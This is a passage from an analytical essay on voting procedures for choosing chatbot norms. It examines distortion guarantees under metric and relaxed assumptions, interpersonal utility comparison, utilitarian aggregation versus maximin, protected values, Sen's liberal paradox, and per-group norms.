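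These findings are compatible because one voter with an unusual ranking can prevent an exact fit, while the comparison with artificial elections measures overall resemblance. Maps with few dimensions probably approximate many people's opinions but rarely fit an electorate exactly.

Neither finding settles whether costs behave like distances. The theorem allows any number of dimensions, so a poor fit in a plane doesn't refute the premise. A perfect fit doesn't confirm it either. In the satire example, every ballot fits a line with the open norm and the 99% at 0 and the restrained norm and the 1% at 1. The premise still fails, because a step along that line costs a devout user 10,000 times as much as it costs Ben.

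### Adding a constant to every cost

If all costs are between 0 and 1, adding 0.5 to each makes the four-term inequality hold. Every cost is then between 0.5 and 1.5, so none can exceed the sum of three others. The rankings and the optimum stay the same.

But even the worst possible choice then satisfies the guarantee. The largest possible cost ratio is now 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, while the guarantee's bound is at least 11, or at least 5 with Plurality Veto. In the satire example, the open norm's ratio falls from 101 to 1.02, although nobody is better off.

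A smaller constant is more useful when the inequality fails only slightly. Suppose the left side never exceeds the right side by more than v. Adding v/2 to every cost adds v/2 to the left side and 3v/2 to the right side, which closes the gap. Applying the sharper bound to the new costs and then converting back to the old ones gives

SC(W) ≤ cμ + (c − 1)v/2

except with probability at most (2/(c − 9))^k. This is a derivation from the published inequalities, not a published result. At c = 22, the limit on the social cost rises from 22μ to about 23μ if v is a tenth of μ, and to 32.5μ if v equals μ. The premise therefore doesn't have to hold exactly, as long as its failures are small compared with the average complaint about the best norm. In the satire example, v is about 10,000 times μ.

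### Ballots that record intensity

Organisers could also ask people how strongly they feel. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) studies ballots on which voters rank the options and can mark any step in the ranking as a strong preference. A step counts as strong if the voter's distance to the better option is at most a fixed fraction α of the distance to the worse one.

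If marking is voluntary, no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, since voters might leave out all the marks. If everybody marks a step exactly when it is strong, a missing mark is informative too. Abbaszadeh and colleagues designed a rule for this case whose distortion is below 3, and far below it if every voter's first strong preference comes near the top of the ranking. They also proved that no deterministic rule can have a distortion below

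1 + 2 × (the larger of α and (1 − α^h)/(1 + α^h))

where h is half the number of options, rounded down. Even with the most favourable α, this lower bound is about 1.83 for two options and 2.41 for ten.

Their results imply that, with ten options and α = 1/2, a rule that uses only the rankings can do at least 2.82 times as badly as one that also uses the marks.

All these results still assume a metric. The marks would not help in the satire example, because a mark only compares one person's two costs with each other. Ben's cost of 0 for the open norm is below any fraction of 0.0001, so he would mark a strong preference, just as the devout user does. The organisers would see 99 strong preferences against 1. A question with a fixed meaning, such as whether a person could live with the other norm, would separate the two groups better.

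The small discussion groups described earlier would not solve the problem either. A group that honestly compared its members' complaints would choose the restrained norm if it had even one devout member, but only about 3% of groups of three would include one. Groups chosen at random would need at least 69 members for most of them to include one.

Abstention could help more. If 99 out of 100 people like Ben don't bother to vote, the devout users narrowly outvote the rest and the restrained norm wins. But the same turnout pattern was a danger under the first premise. The organisers can't tell whether low turnout is correcting a mistake or causing one, because that depends on costs they can't see.

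### Complaints that grow faster than distance

The triangle inequality also fails if people mind large differences disproportionately. Suppose someone who is twice as far from a norm is four times as unhappy, so that costs are squared distances. Between 0 and 2 on a line, the direct route costs 4, while two steps of length 1 cost only 2 in total. Squared distances still satisfy a weaker inequality with λ = 2:

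d(x, z) ≤ λ × (d(x, y) + d(y, z))

Anagnostides, Fotakis and Patsilinakos (2021), in *Dimensionality, Coordination, and Robustness in Voting*, proved that under this inequality no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below λ² + λ + 1. The distortion-3 rule by Gkatzelis and colleagues guarantees at most 2λ² + λ. Both bounds are 3 when λ = 1. When λ = 2, the lower bound is 7 and the upper bound is 10. For squared straight-line distances, the lower bound is about 5.83.

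The tail guarantee keeps its exponential form for squared distances, as the steps of the earlier proof show. (The following bounds are derivations too.) Let X now be the closest proposer's ordinary distance from the optimum O, before squaring. The average squared distance from O is μ, so more than half of all people are within √(2μ) of O. The chain of two contests then puts the winner W within 4√(2μ) + 2X of O. The square root of an average of squared distances obeys the triangle inequality as well, which gives

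√SC(W) ≤ √μ + 4√(2μ) + 2X, or about 6.66√μ + 2X

If the cost ratio exceeds c, every proposer must be at least (√c − 6.66)√μ/2 from O. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared distances, limits the chance of this:

P(cost ratio > c) ≤ (2/(√c − 6.66))^(2k), for c above 75

With Plurality Veto, the same reasoning gives √SC(W) ≤ 3√μ + 2X and a tail of (2/(√c − 3))^(2k) for c above 25. To keep the risk that the ratio exceeds 100 under 1%, the organisers need five proposers with the Copeland rule or two with Plurality Veto. With ordinary distances, two proposers are enough under the Copeland rule.

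So the exact form of the triangle inequality matters less than it might seem, although a guarantee that starts at 25 or 75 is weak. A larger λ doesn't help with the satire example, because λ would have to be at least 100, and the lower bound on distortion would then be 10,101.

### Norms that differ by degree

The premise is most plausible for norms that differ by degree along dimensions everybody recognises, such as the length of a health warning, the amount of detail about shoplifting methods, or the sum an AI agent may spend before it must ask its user. *An Analysis Framework for Metric Voting based on LP Duality* likewise interprets distance as a measure of how similar a voter's and a candidate's positions are on key issues.

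Suppose two norms set spending limits of $20 and $25, and each person's cost is the difference between the actual limit and the one they want. Someone who wants $22 has costs of 2 and 3 and is nearly content with both norms, which is good evidence that the norms are nearly the same. Someone who wants $500 dislikes both but has little reason to care which wins. Nobody's costs for the two norms can differ by more than 5, as the four-term inequality requires.

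The premise can also hold when people fall into separate camps. If everyone has cost 0 for their own camp's norm and cost 1 for every other, the costs satisfy a stronger condition than the triangle inequality. Under this condition, the direct route is at most as long as the longer leg of any detour. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the distortion-3 rule by Gkatzelis and colleagues then has a distortion of 2, the lowest possible for a deterministic rule under this condition.

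Even on a line, people may differ in how much a given step matters to them. An extra $5 is a bigger risk for someone with little money. To allow for this, let each person's cost be their distance from the norm multiplied by their sensitivity. Choose the units so that the least sensitive person has sensitivity 1, and let s be the average sensitivity. The average distance from the optimum is then at most μ, so the chain of contests still puts W within 8μ + 2X of O. Moving the norm by that distance adds at most s times as much to the average person's cost:

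SC(W) ≤ (1 + 8s)μ + 2sX

This derivation, which is not in the published papers, gives a tail of (2s/(c − 1 − 8s))^k for c above 1 + 10s.

| Average sensitivity, if the lowest is 1 | Cost ratio at which the guarantee starts | Proposers for a 1% risk at c = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 |
| 4 | 41 | 7 |
| 10 | 101 | no bound |

The guarantee can therefore hold when people differ moderately in sensitivity. It can also hold when some voters don't care at all, as long as they are fewer than half and the proof counts their votes like the wrong votes under the second premise. In the satire example, s is about 101 and nearly all the voters hardly care. A vote on an agent's spending limit probably fits the premise much better, because most people who use agents have some money at stake.

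## Fourth premise: the lowest total cost is the right target

If the first three premises hold, a few proposers and a vote will probably keep the average cost within a known multiple of the lowest possible average. That is a reason to choose norms this way only if a norm ought to have a low average cost. The fourth premise, that it should, combines three claims: we can compare one person's cost with another's, we should add the costs up, and every cost counts, whatever its source.

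### Comparing one person's cost with another's

Many economists once argued that a pound is worth more to a poor person than to a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins (1932) replied that nobody can check this. Two observers who disagree about which of two goods A prefers can ask A or watch what A does. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, because each could claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind.

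Robbins accepted that people make such comparisons every day, but he called them conventions. If a member of another society insisted that his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as a lower caste, we could call this hateful but could not prove him wrong. Mises Wire points out that Robbins's later article, from 1938, held that such comparisons rest on value judgements rather than science, and did not dismiss them as meaningless.

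Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, answered with the example of a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. Anyone who gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most is comparing other people's satisfaction. We do this by estimating how a person with each friend's tastes and background would feel. These estimates are often wrong, especially across cultures, but that doesn't make the comparison meaningless.

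Harsanyi conceded that some comparisons may be impossible. If I don't enjoy an obscure form of abstract art, I may be unable to tell whether its admirers enjoy it as much as they claim. He thought that few public decisions depend on such cases, but decisions about chatbot norms may be an exception. Anyone who has lost money can imagine how bad it is when an AI agent overspends, but a person without religion may find it very hard to judge how bad a joke about a sacred figure is for a believer.

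How much we need to compare costs between people depends on what we want to know. Harsanyi distinguishes comparing levels (who is worse off?) from comparing differences (who loses more from a change?), and credits the economist Amartya Sen with pointing out that either might be possible without the other. We only need to compare differences to find the optimum. If we add 0.5 to all of one person's costs, every norm's total rises by the same amount and the optimum stays the same.

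The cost ratio also needs a common zero point, because adding a constant to every cost changes the ratio, as in the satire example. The tail guarantee therefore requires more comparability than utilitarianism does. The triangle inequality also involves comparing different people's costs, so someone who agrees with Robbins would have to treat the third premise as a convention too. Most work on distortion skips this debate. In their 2016 paper, Goel and colleagues say that they take such comparisons for granted, although the comparisons make more sense in some contexts than in others.

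People don't have to agree on one scale for the theorem to apply, because the procedure uses only rankings. The theorem holds separately for every set of costs that fits the rankings and forms a metric. If two observers disagree about how serious some people's complaints are, the guarantee holds relative to each observer's own optimum, as long as both sets of costs meet those conditions.

Rough comparisons can also be enough. Suppose we know only that each person's cost is between one and two times their distance from the norm. Then the average sensitivity is at most 2, and by the earlier bound for unequal sensitivities, the guarantee starts at a cost ratio of at most 21.

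### Adding the costs up

Robbins also argued that even if we could measure total satisfaction, it would not follow that anyone ought to increase it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk write in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that the utilitarians Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took adding up people's welfare for granted, but Harsanyi argued for it.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) summarise the two main conditions of his 1955 theorem in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. First, society's preferences follow expected utility theory, so the value of a gamble is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Second, if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is society. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

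A case with two people shows why:

| Norm | Cost to the first person | Cost to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected cost of 0.5, the same as C. Both people are therefore indifferent between the coin toss and C, and by the second condition society is too. By the first condition, the coin toss is as bad as the average of A and B. So if A and B are equally bad, C is as bad as either of them, even though it shares the burden equally.

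Someone who thinks C is fairer than A has to reject one of the theorem's conditions. They could say that C is better than the coin toss even if everyone involved is indifferent between the two, because the toss is certain to leave one person with the whole burden. Or they could say that the toss is better than imposing A, because it gives both people a chance of avoiding the burden. Neither reply seems unreasonable. The theorem also doesn't determine how much weight each person gets, so treating everyone equally needs a separate argument.

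The disagreement matters more when the burden is very uneven. Suppose one norm makes a chatbot add a pointless warning to every answer about medicines, which puts a burden of 0.1 on each of 1,000 people. Another norm drops the warning but makes the chatbot refuse to discuss doses. This puts a burden of 2 on each of 50 people who care for sick relatives and none on anyone else.

| | Warning for everyone | Refusal that hurts 50 carers |
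|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 100 | 100 |
| Cost to the worst-off person | 0.1 | 2 |
| Total of the squared costs | 10 | 200 |

Someone who adds costs has to be indifferent between the two norms. A defender of adding would reply that the numbers already include how serious each complaint is, so giving serious complaints extra weight in the total would count severity twice. If going without dosage information is more than twenty times as bad as reading a warning, the carers' cost should be higher than 2, and the total would favour the warning.

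The critic answers that the carers get nothing from the small relief of the other 950 people. One person can sensibly accept a bad day in exchange for many slightly better ones, because that person lives through all of them. Among 1,000 people, some bear the loss while others receive the gain. The philosopher John Rawls made this objection to utilitarianism. Harsanyi describes Rawls's alternative as a maximin principle, which judges a society mainly by how well off its worst-off members are.

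Maximin also has an awkward consequence. If a change lowers the worst-off person's cost from 1 to 0.99 but raises the cost of 999 others from 0 to 0.98, strict maximin requires the change, because the worst-off person ends up slightly better off. Maximin still faces the problem of comparing costs between people, since we have to know who is worst off.

The third premise rules out the example with the carers. Most people there have a cost of 0.1 for the warning and 0 for the refusal. If a carer's cost for the warning is also 0.1, then by the four-term inequality their cost for the refusal is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2, not 2. A metric therefore limits how unevenly a change of norm can affect people, so those who object to adding up costs also get a guarantee.

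### What a critic of adding still gets

The proof of the theorem places the winner W within 8μ + 2X of the optimum O, where X is the closest proposer's distance from O. Fain and colleagues use this to limit the average cost. But the triangle inequality applies to each person i separately:

d(i, W) ≤ d(i, O) + 8μ + 2X

So nobody's cost under the winner exceeds their cost under the optimum by more than 8μ + 2X. The limit covers everyone at once, because X depends only on the draw. It exceeds tμ only if every proposer is farther than (t − 8)μ/2 from O, which gives

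P(anyone's extra cost > tμ) ≤ (2/(t − 8))^k, for t above 10

Plurality Veto does better here as well. The distance between O and W is at most the length of a detour through any person, and these detours average μ + SC(W). Since the winner's social cost is at most 3μ + 2X, as shown earlier, nobody's extra cost is above 4μ + 2X. These limits are derived from the published inequalities. The table shows the highest extra cost that any individual could have, except with a probability of 0.8%.

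| Proposers | Copeland rule | Plurality Veto |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18μ | 14μ |
| 12 | 11μ | 7μ |

Whether 18μ is a useful limit depends on how content people are with the optimum. If the worst possible cost is 1 and μ is 0.05, the limit is 0.9 and protects hardly anyone. If μ is 0.01, the limit is 0.18.

A random panel can offer the same kind of protection. If a panel of 100 finds the norm with the lowest total cost to its members, the tail guarantee by Brustle and colleagues implies with 99% confidence that nobody loses more than about 2.9μ compared with the optimum.

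All these limits compare a person's cost under the winner with the same person's cost under the optimum, so they don't protect someone whose cost is high under the optimum. Suppose 95 of 100 people want a chatbot to answer questions about shoplifting methods in full, and five shopkeepers want it to refuse. On the line from 0 to 1, a full answer is the optimum, with an average cost of μ = 0.05, and each shopkeeper has a cost of 1, or 20μ. If the full answer wins, nobody has any extra cost, so the guarantee holds, even though the shopkeepers get the worst norm available to them. More proposers make this result more likely.

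A critic who cares only about the worst-off person would choose the compromise at 0.5, which costs everyone 0.5. The procedure offers this critic a surprisingly strong guarantee. Let Z be the norm under which the worst-off person is best off, and let M be that person's cost. The winner W is some proposer j's favourite, so it costs j no more than Z does, which is at most M. For any person i,

d(i, W) ≤ d(i, Z) + d(j, Z) + d(j, W) ≤ 3M

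This holds in every run, with any number of proposers and any voting rule, even random dictatorship. So a strict follower of maximin who accepts the triangle inequality doesn't need the tail guarantee or the vote. But this is mostly because maximin ignores how many people bear the worst cost. In the shopkeepers' case, it treats a full answer and a refusal as equally bad because both leave the worst-off person with a cost of 1, although 95 people bear that cost under the refusal and only five under the full answer.

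Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, study a measure that covers everything between these extremes. For each group size m, they add up the m largest individual costs under the chosen norm and divide by the lowest such sum under any norm. The fairness ratio is the largest of these quotients. The quotient for m = 1 considers only the worst-off person's cost, and the quotient for the whole group is the ordinary cost ratio.

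For any given rankings, a norm's worst-case fairness ratio is provably at most 2 higher than its distortion, and the gap can come arbitrarily close to 2. The gap is smaller for some rules. The Copeland rule's fairness ratio is at most 5 if all the norms are on the ballot, the same as its distortion, and random dictatorship's is at most 3 on average.

A similar step extends the tail guarantee. If the winner's cost ratio is at most c, its social cost is at most c times that of any norm Z. The distance between W and Z is at most SC(W) + SC(Z), so moving from Z to W adds at most (c + 1) × SC(Z) to anyone's cost. The m people who are worst off under Z have an average cost of at least SC(Z). Their counterparts under W therefore have an average cost of at most c + 2 times as much. (This too is a derivation.)

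With 12 proposers and Plurality Veto, the fairness ratio is at most 8 with 99% confidence, for every group size at once. A company could therefore rely on the guarantee without first deciding exactly how much priority the worst-off deserve. But it would still have to accept the metric, and a factor of 8 allows results that many people would call unfair.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people have values they say they would not give up for anything, which psychologists call protected values. A believer might say that no benefit to other users could justify a chatbot that mocks a sacred figure.

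Taken literally, this gives the norm an infinite cost for the believer, which makes the average cost infinite. If another person objects just as absolutely to any restriction on speech, every norm may have an infinite social cost. Then no norm is optimal, and the cost ratio would be infinity divided by infinity. A metric doesn't allow infinite distances anyway. If one person's cost were infinite for one norm and finite for another, the four-term inequality would require everybody else to have an infinite cost for at least one of the two.

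Replacing infinity with a large number doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one person in a group of 10,000 has a protected value against an open norm, while a restriction would cost each of the others 0.01, or about 100 in total. The restriction has the lower total cost if the objection counts as 1,000, but the open norm does if it counts as 10. The result depends on the number chosen, and the person who holds the value would reject any number.

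Capping everyone's cost at the same maximum, say 1, would stop people from claiming ever larger costs. But the mild annoyance of 101 people, at 0.01 each, would then outweigh one person's absolute objection.

The vote avoids this arithmetic because a ballot based on a protected value counts the same as any other. For the same reason, we can't tell from the ballots whether anyone holds such a value.

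People's refusal to consider a trade may depend on how the question describes it, so organisers should not always take a refusal literally. Many people may refuse even to consider whether a hospital should let a child die to save $1 million. The same people may weigh the options if a survey asks whether the hospital should spend the million on one child's transplant or on equipment that would save several other children. Yet the two choices have the same consequences if the hospital would spend its savings on the equipment.

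Questions about chatbots can mislead in the same way. "Should a chatbot ever reveal something a person could use to hurt themselves?" seems to have only one decent answer, but the question leaves out that the same refusal would keep a nurse from learning the highest safe dose of a painkiller. Before treating a value as absolute, organisers could show people a few cases like the nurse's. If someone still refuses every trade, no finite cost represents their view, and the organisers would then have to decide separately whether the value should be protected from the vote.

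### Which costs should count

A total includes every cost that people feel, including their discomfort about other people's private lives. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives two examples of choices that society should leave to you, even if most people are nosey enough to care: the colour of your own walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. But if sleeping on your back has a cost of 1 for you, and your sleeping on your belly has a cost of 0.002 for each of a thousand other people, the totals are 1 and 2, so the total is lowest when you sleep on your back.

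Conversations with a chatbot are often just as private. Suppose 40 of 100 adults want a chatbot to write erotic fiction for them, and the other 60 object just as strongly to it doing so for anyone. If everyone's costs count, a ban has the lowest total cost, at 40 compared with 60 for permission. If only the costs to the people in the conversation count, permission is the optimum, with a cost of zero.

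Philosophers call it laundering preferences when some preferences are removed before the rest are added up. The best argument for laundering is that without it, the case for a norm that disadvantages a minority gets stronger the more people are prejudiced against that minority.

It is hard to decide which preferences to remove. Ignoring every cost that comes from someone else's conversation would be wrong, because shopkeepers lose stock when a chatbot teaches people to steal. We would have to distinguish harm from disapproval, and people disagree about this too. Some of the 60 objectors may just find erotic fiction distasteful, while others believe it damages relationships. A ballot does not record a voter's reasons, and anyone with the power to discard preferences could discard their opponents' preferences.

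Organisers also can't remove some costs from the result just by announcing that they don't count, because voters would still vote on everything they care about. Measured by the remaining costs, a vote based on disapproval is like the wrong votes under the second premise. If half or more of the votes are of this kind, as in the example with 60 objectors, there is no limit on the winner's social cost.

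Sen's main result is that even a minimal protection for private choices can conflict with what everyone wants. In his best-known case, which Econlib retells, two people, Prude and Lewd, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd do so. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If we give each option a cost of 0, 1 or 2 according to its place in a person's ranking, we get:

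| | Cost to Prude | Cost to Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude reads it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Lewd reads it | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Nobody reads it | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose each person has the right to decide whether he reads the book. Prude then chooses not to read it, and Lewd chooses to read it. But both would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, and the option that results from respecting their rights has the highest total cost of the three in this example.

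One reply is that unanimous preferences should settle which rights people have, but not how each person uses them. Prude and Lewd might both want a general right to choose their own reading, even though it leaves them both worse off in this case. On this view, a low total cost is the wrong standard for choices protected by such rights, though it could still be a good one for everything else.

### Limits fixed before the vote

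A company could apply this view by fixing certain rights first and holding the vote only among norms that respect them. OpenAI's split between fixed rules and defaults is similar, although the public votes on neither.

Such limits don't weaken the theorem's constants. If each proposer names their favourite permitted norm, the proof works as before, with the best permitted norm in place of O. The organisers have to announce the limits before people propose. If they strike out forbidden proposals afterwards without asking for new ones, they lose proposers and have to draw more.

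The guarantee then compares the winner with the best permitted norm, which can have a much higher social cost than the best norm overall. If no norm in the shopkeepers' case may give anyone a cost above 0.6, only the compromise is permitted, and it gives each of the 100 people a cost of 0.5. The limit lowers the five shopkeepers' total cost by 2.5 and raises the total for the other 95 people by 47.5. Some protections justify such an increase, but a company that hides it by reporting only the new cost ratio would mislead people.

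Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to build a similar limit into training. They set a floor for each person's welfare and look for the model with the highest total welfare among those that meet every floor. The solution still maximises a weighted sum of welfare, with extra weight on people who would otherwise fall below their floors. A natural floor is the welfare each person would have under a model that chooses at random between two responses.

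The idea was tested on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have, and so did standard training on human comparisons. With floors, nobody fell below their floor, but average welfare declined as the floors rose. A small number of people accounted for most of this decline, because protecting them greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

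This guarantee applies to each person however well or badly the optimum treats them, so it gives the shopkeepers protection that the tail guarantee doesn't. It also requires much more information than a ballot of rankings contains. Wojtowicz and colleagues use many comparisons to estimate how strongly each person feels, and they assume that a fixed list of features captures people's preferences. If the floors are too high, there may be no model that satisfies all of them.

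Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should set the limits. A simple majority vote on rights would let the majority control the protections that others need against it. Requiring a larger majority to remove a protection than to choose an ordinary norm would reduce this risk, but would also make bad limits harder to correct.

### Different norms for different people

Many disputes about fairness arise because one norm has to serve everyone. In the two-camp case, whichever norm wins, one camp has a cost of 1 when its best norm would have given it a cost of 0. So no voting rule can keep every group's cost within a fixed multiple of the lowest cost it could have had.

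This changes if the model can treat users differently. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses, each of which has utility 1 for one type and 0 for the other. If all users have the same chance of getting each response, the average utility is 1/2. If the model knows each user's type, it can give every user the response they prefer, which raises the average to 1. The guarantee for each group compares the average utility of the group's members with the best that any single mixture of responses could give them. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the company allows the model to give, the group eventually gets close to the best possible result.

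In their test with coffee ratings, two methods that learned one mixture of coffees for everybody, one of them Nash learning, raised average satisfaction compared with serving the coffees at random, but lowered it for several groups. Relative to its own best mixture, the worst-off group did better under random serving (a distortion of 1.12) than under either method (at least 1.25).

The company has to list the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to. Someone whose group is not on the list is covered only by the guarantees for the larger groups they belong to. Small groups also need more data, since a group that makes up 1% of users gets roughly the same precision from 100,000 comparisons as the whole population gets from 1,000. The results also assume a model of how people choose between responses rather than a metric.

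Each community could instead use the original procedure to choose its own norm. The tail guarantee would then compare each community's result with that community's own optimum. With 100 communities, five proposers in each are enough, by the sharper bound, to keep the chance that any community's cost ratio exceeds 22 below 1%. That is 500 proposers in total, compared with three for a single norm. The average cost under the communities' own optima can't be higher than under the best common norm, and it is much lower if people with similar views belong to the same community. However, people who disagree with their community still have to live with its norm.

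In the 55-to-45 dispute about neutrality on abortion, each user could choose through an account setting, which would satisfy everyone who cares only about their own conversations. No vote would be needed, except perhaps on the default.

Individual settings work badly when one person's conversation affects another. A shopkeeper gains nothing from setting her chatbot to refuse questions about shoplifting if a thief can set his to answer them.
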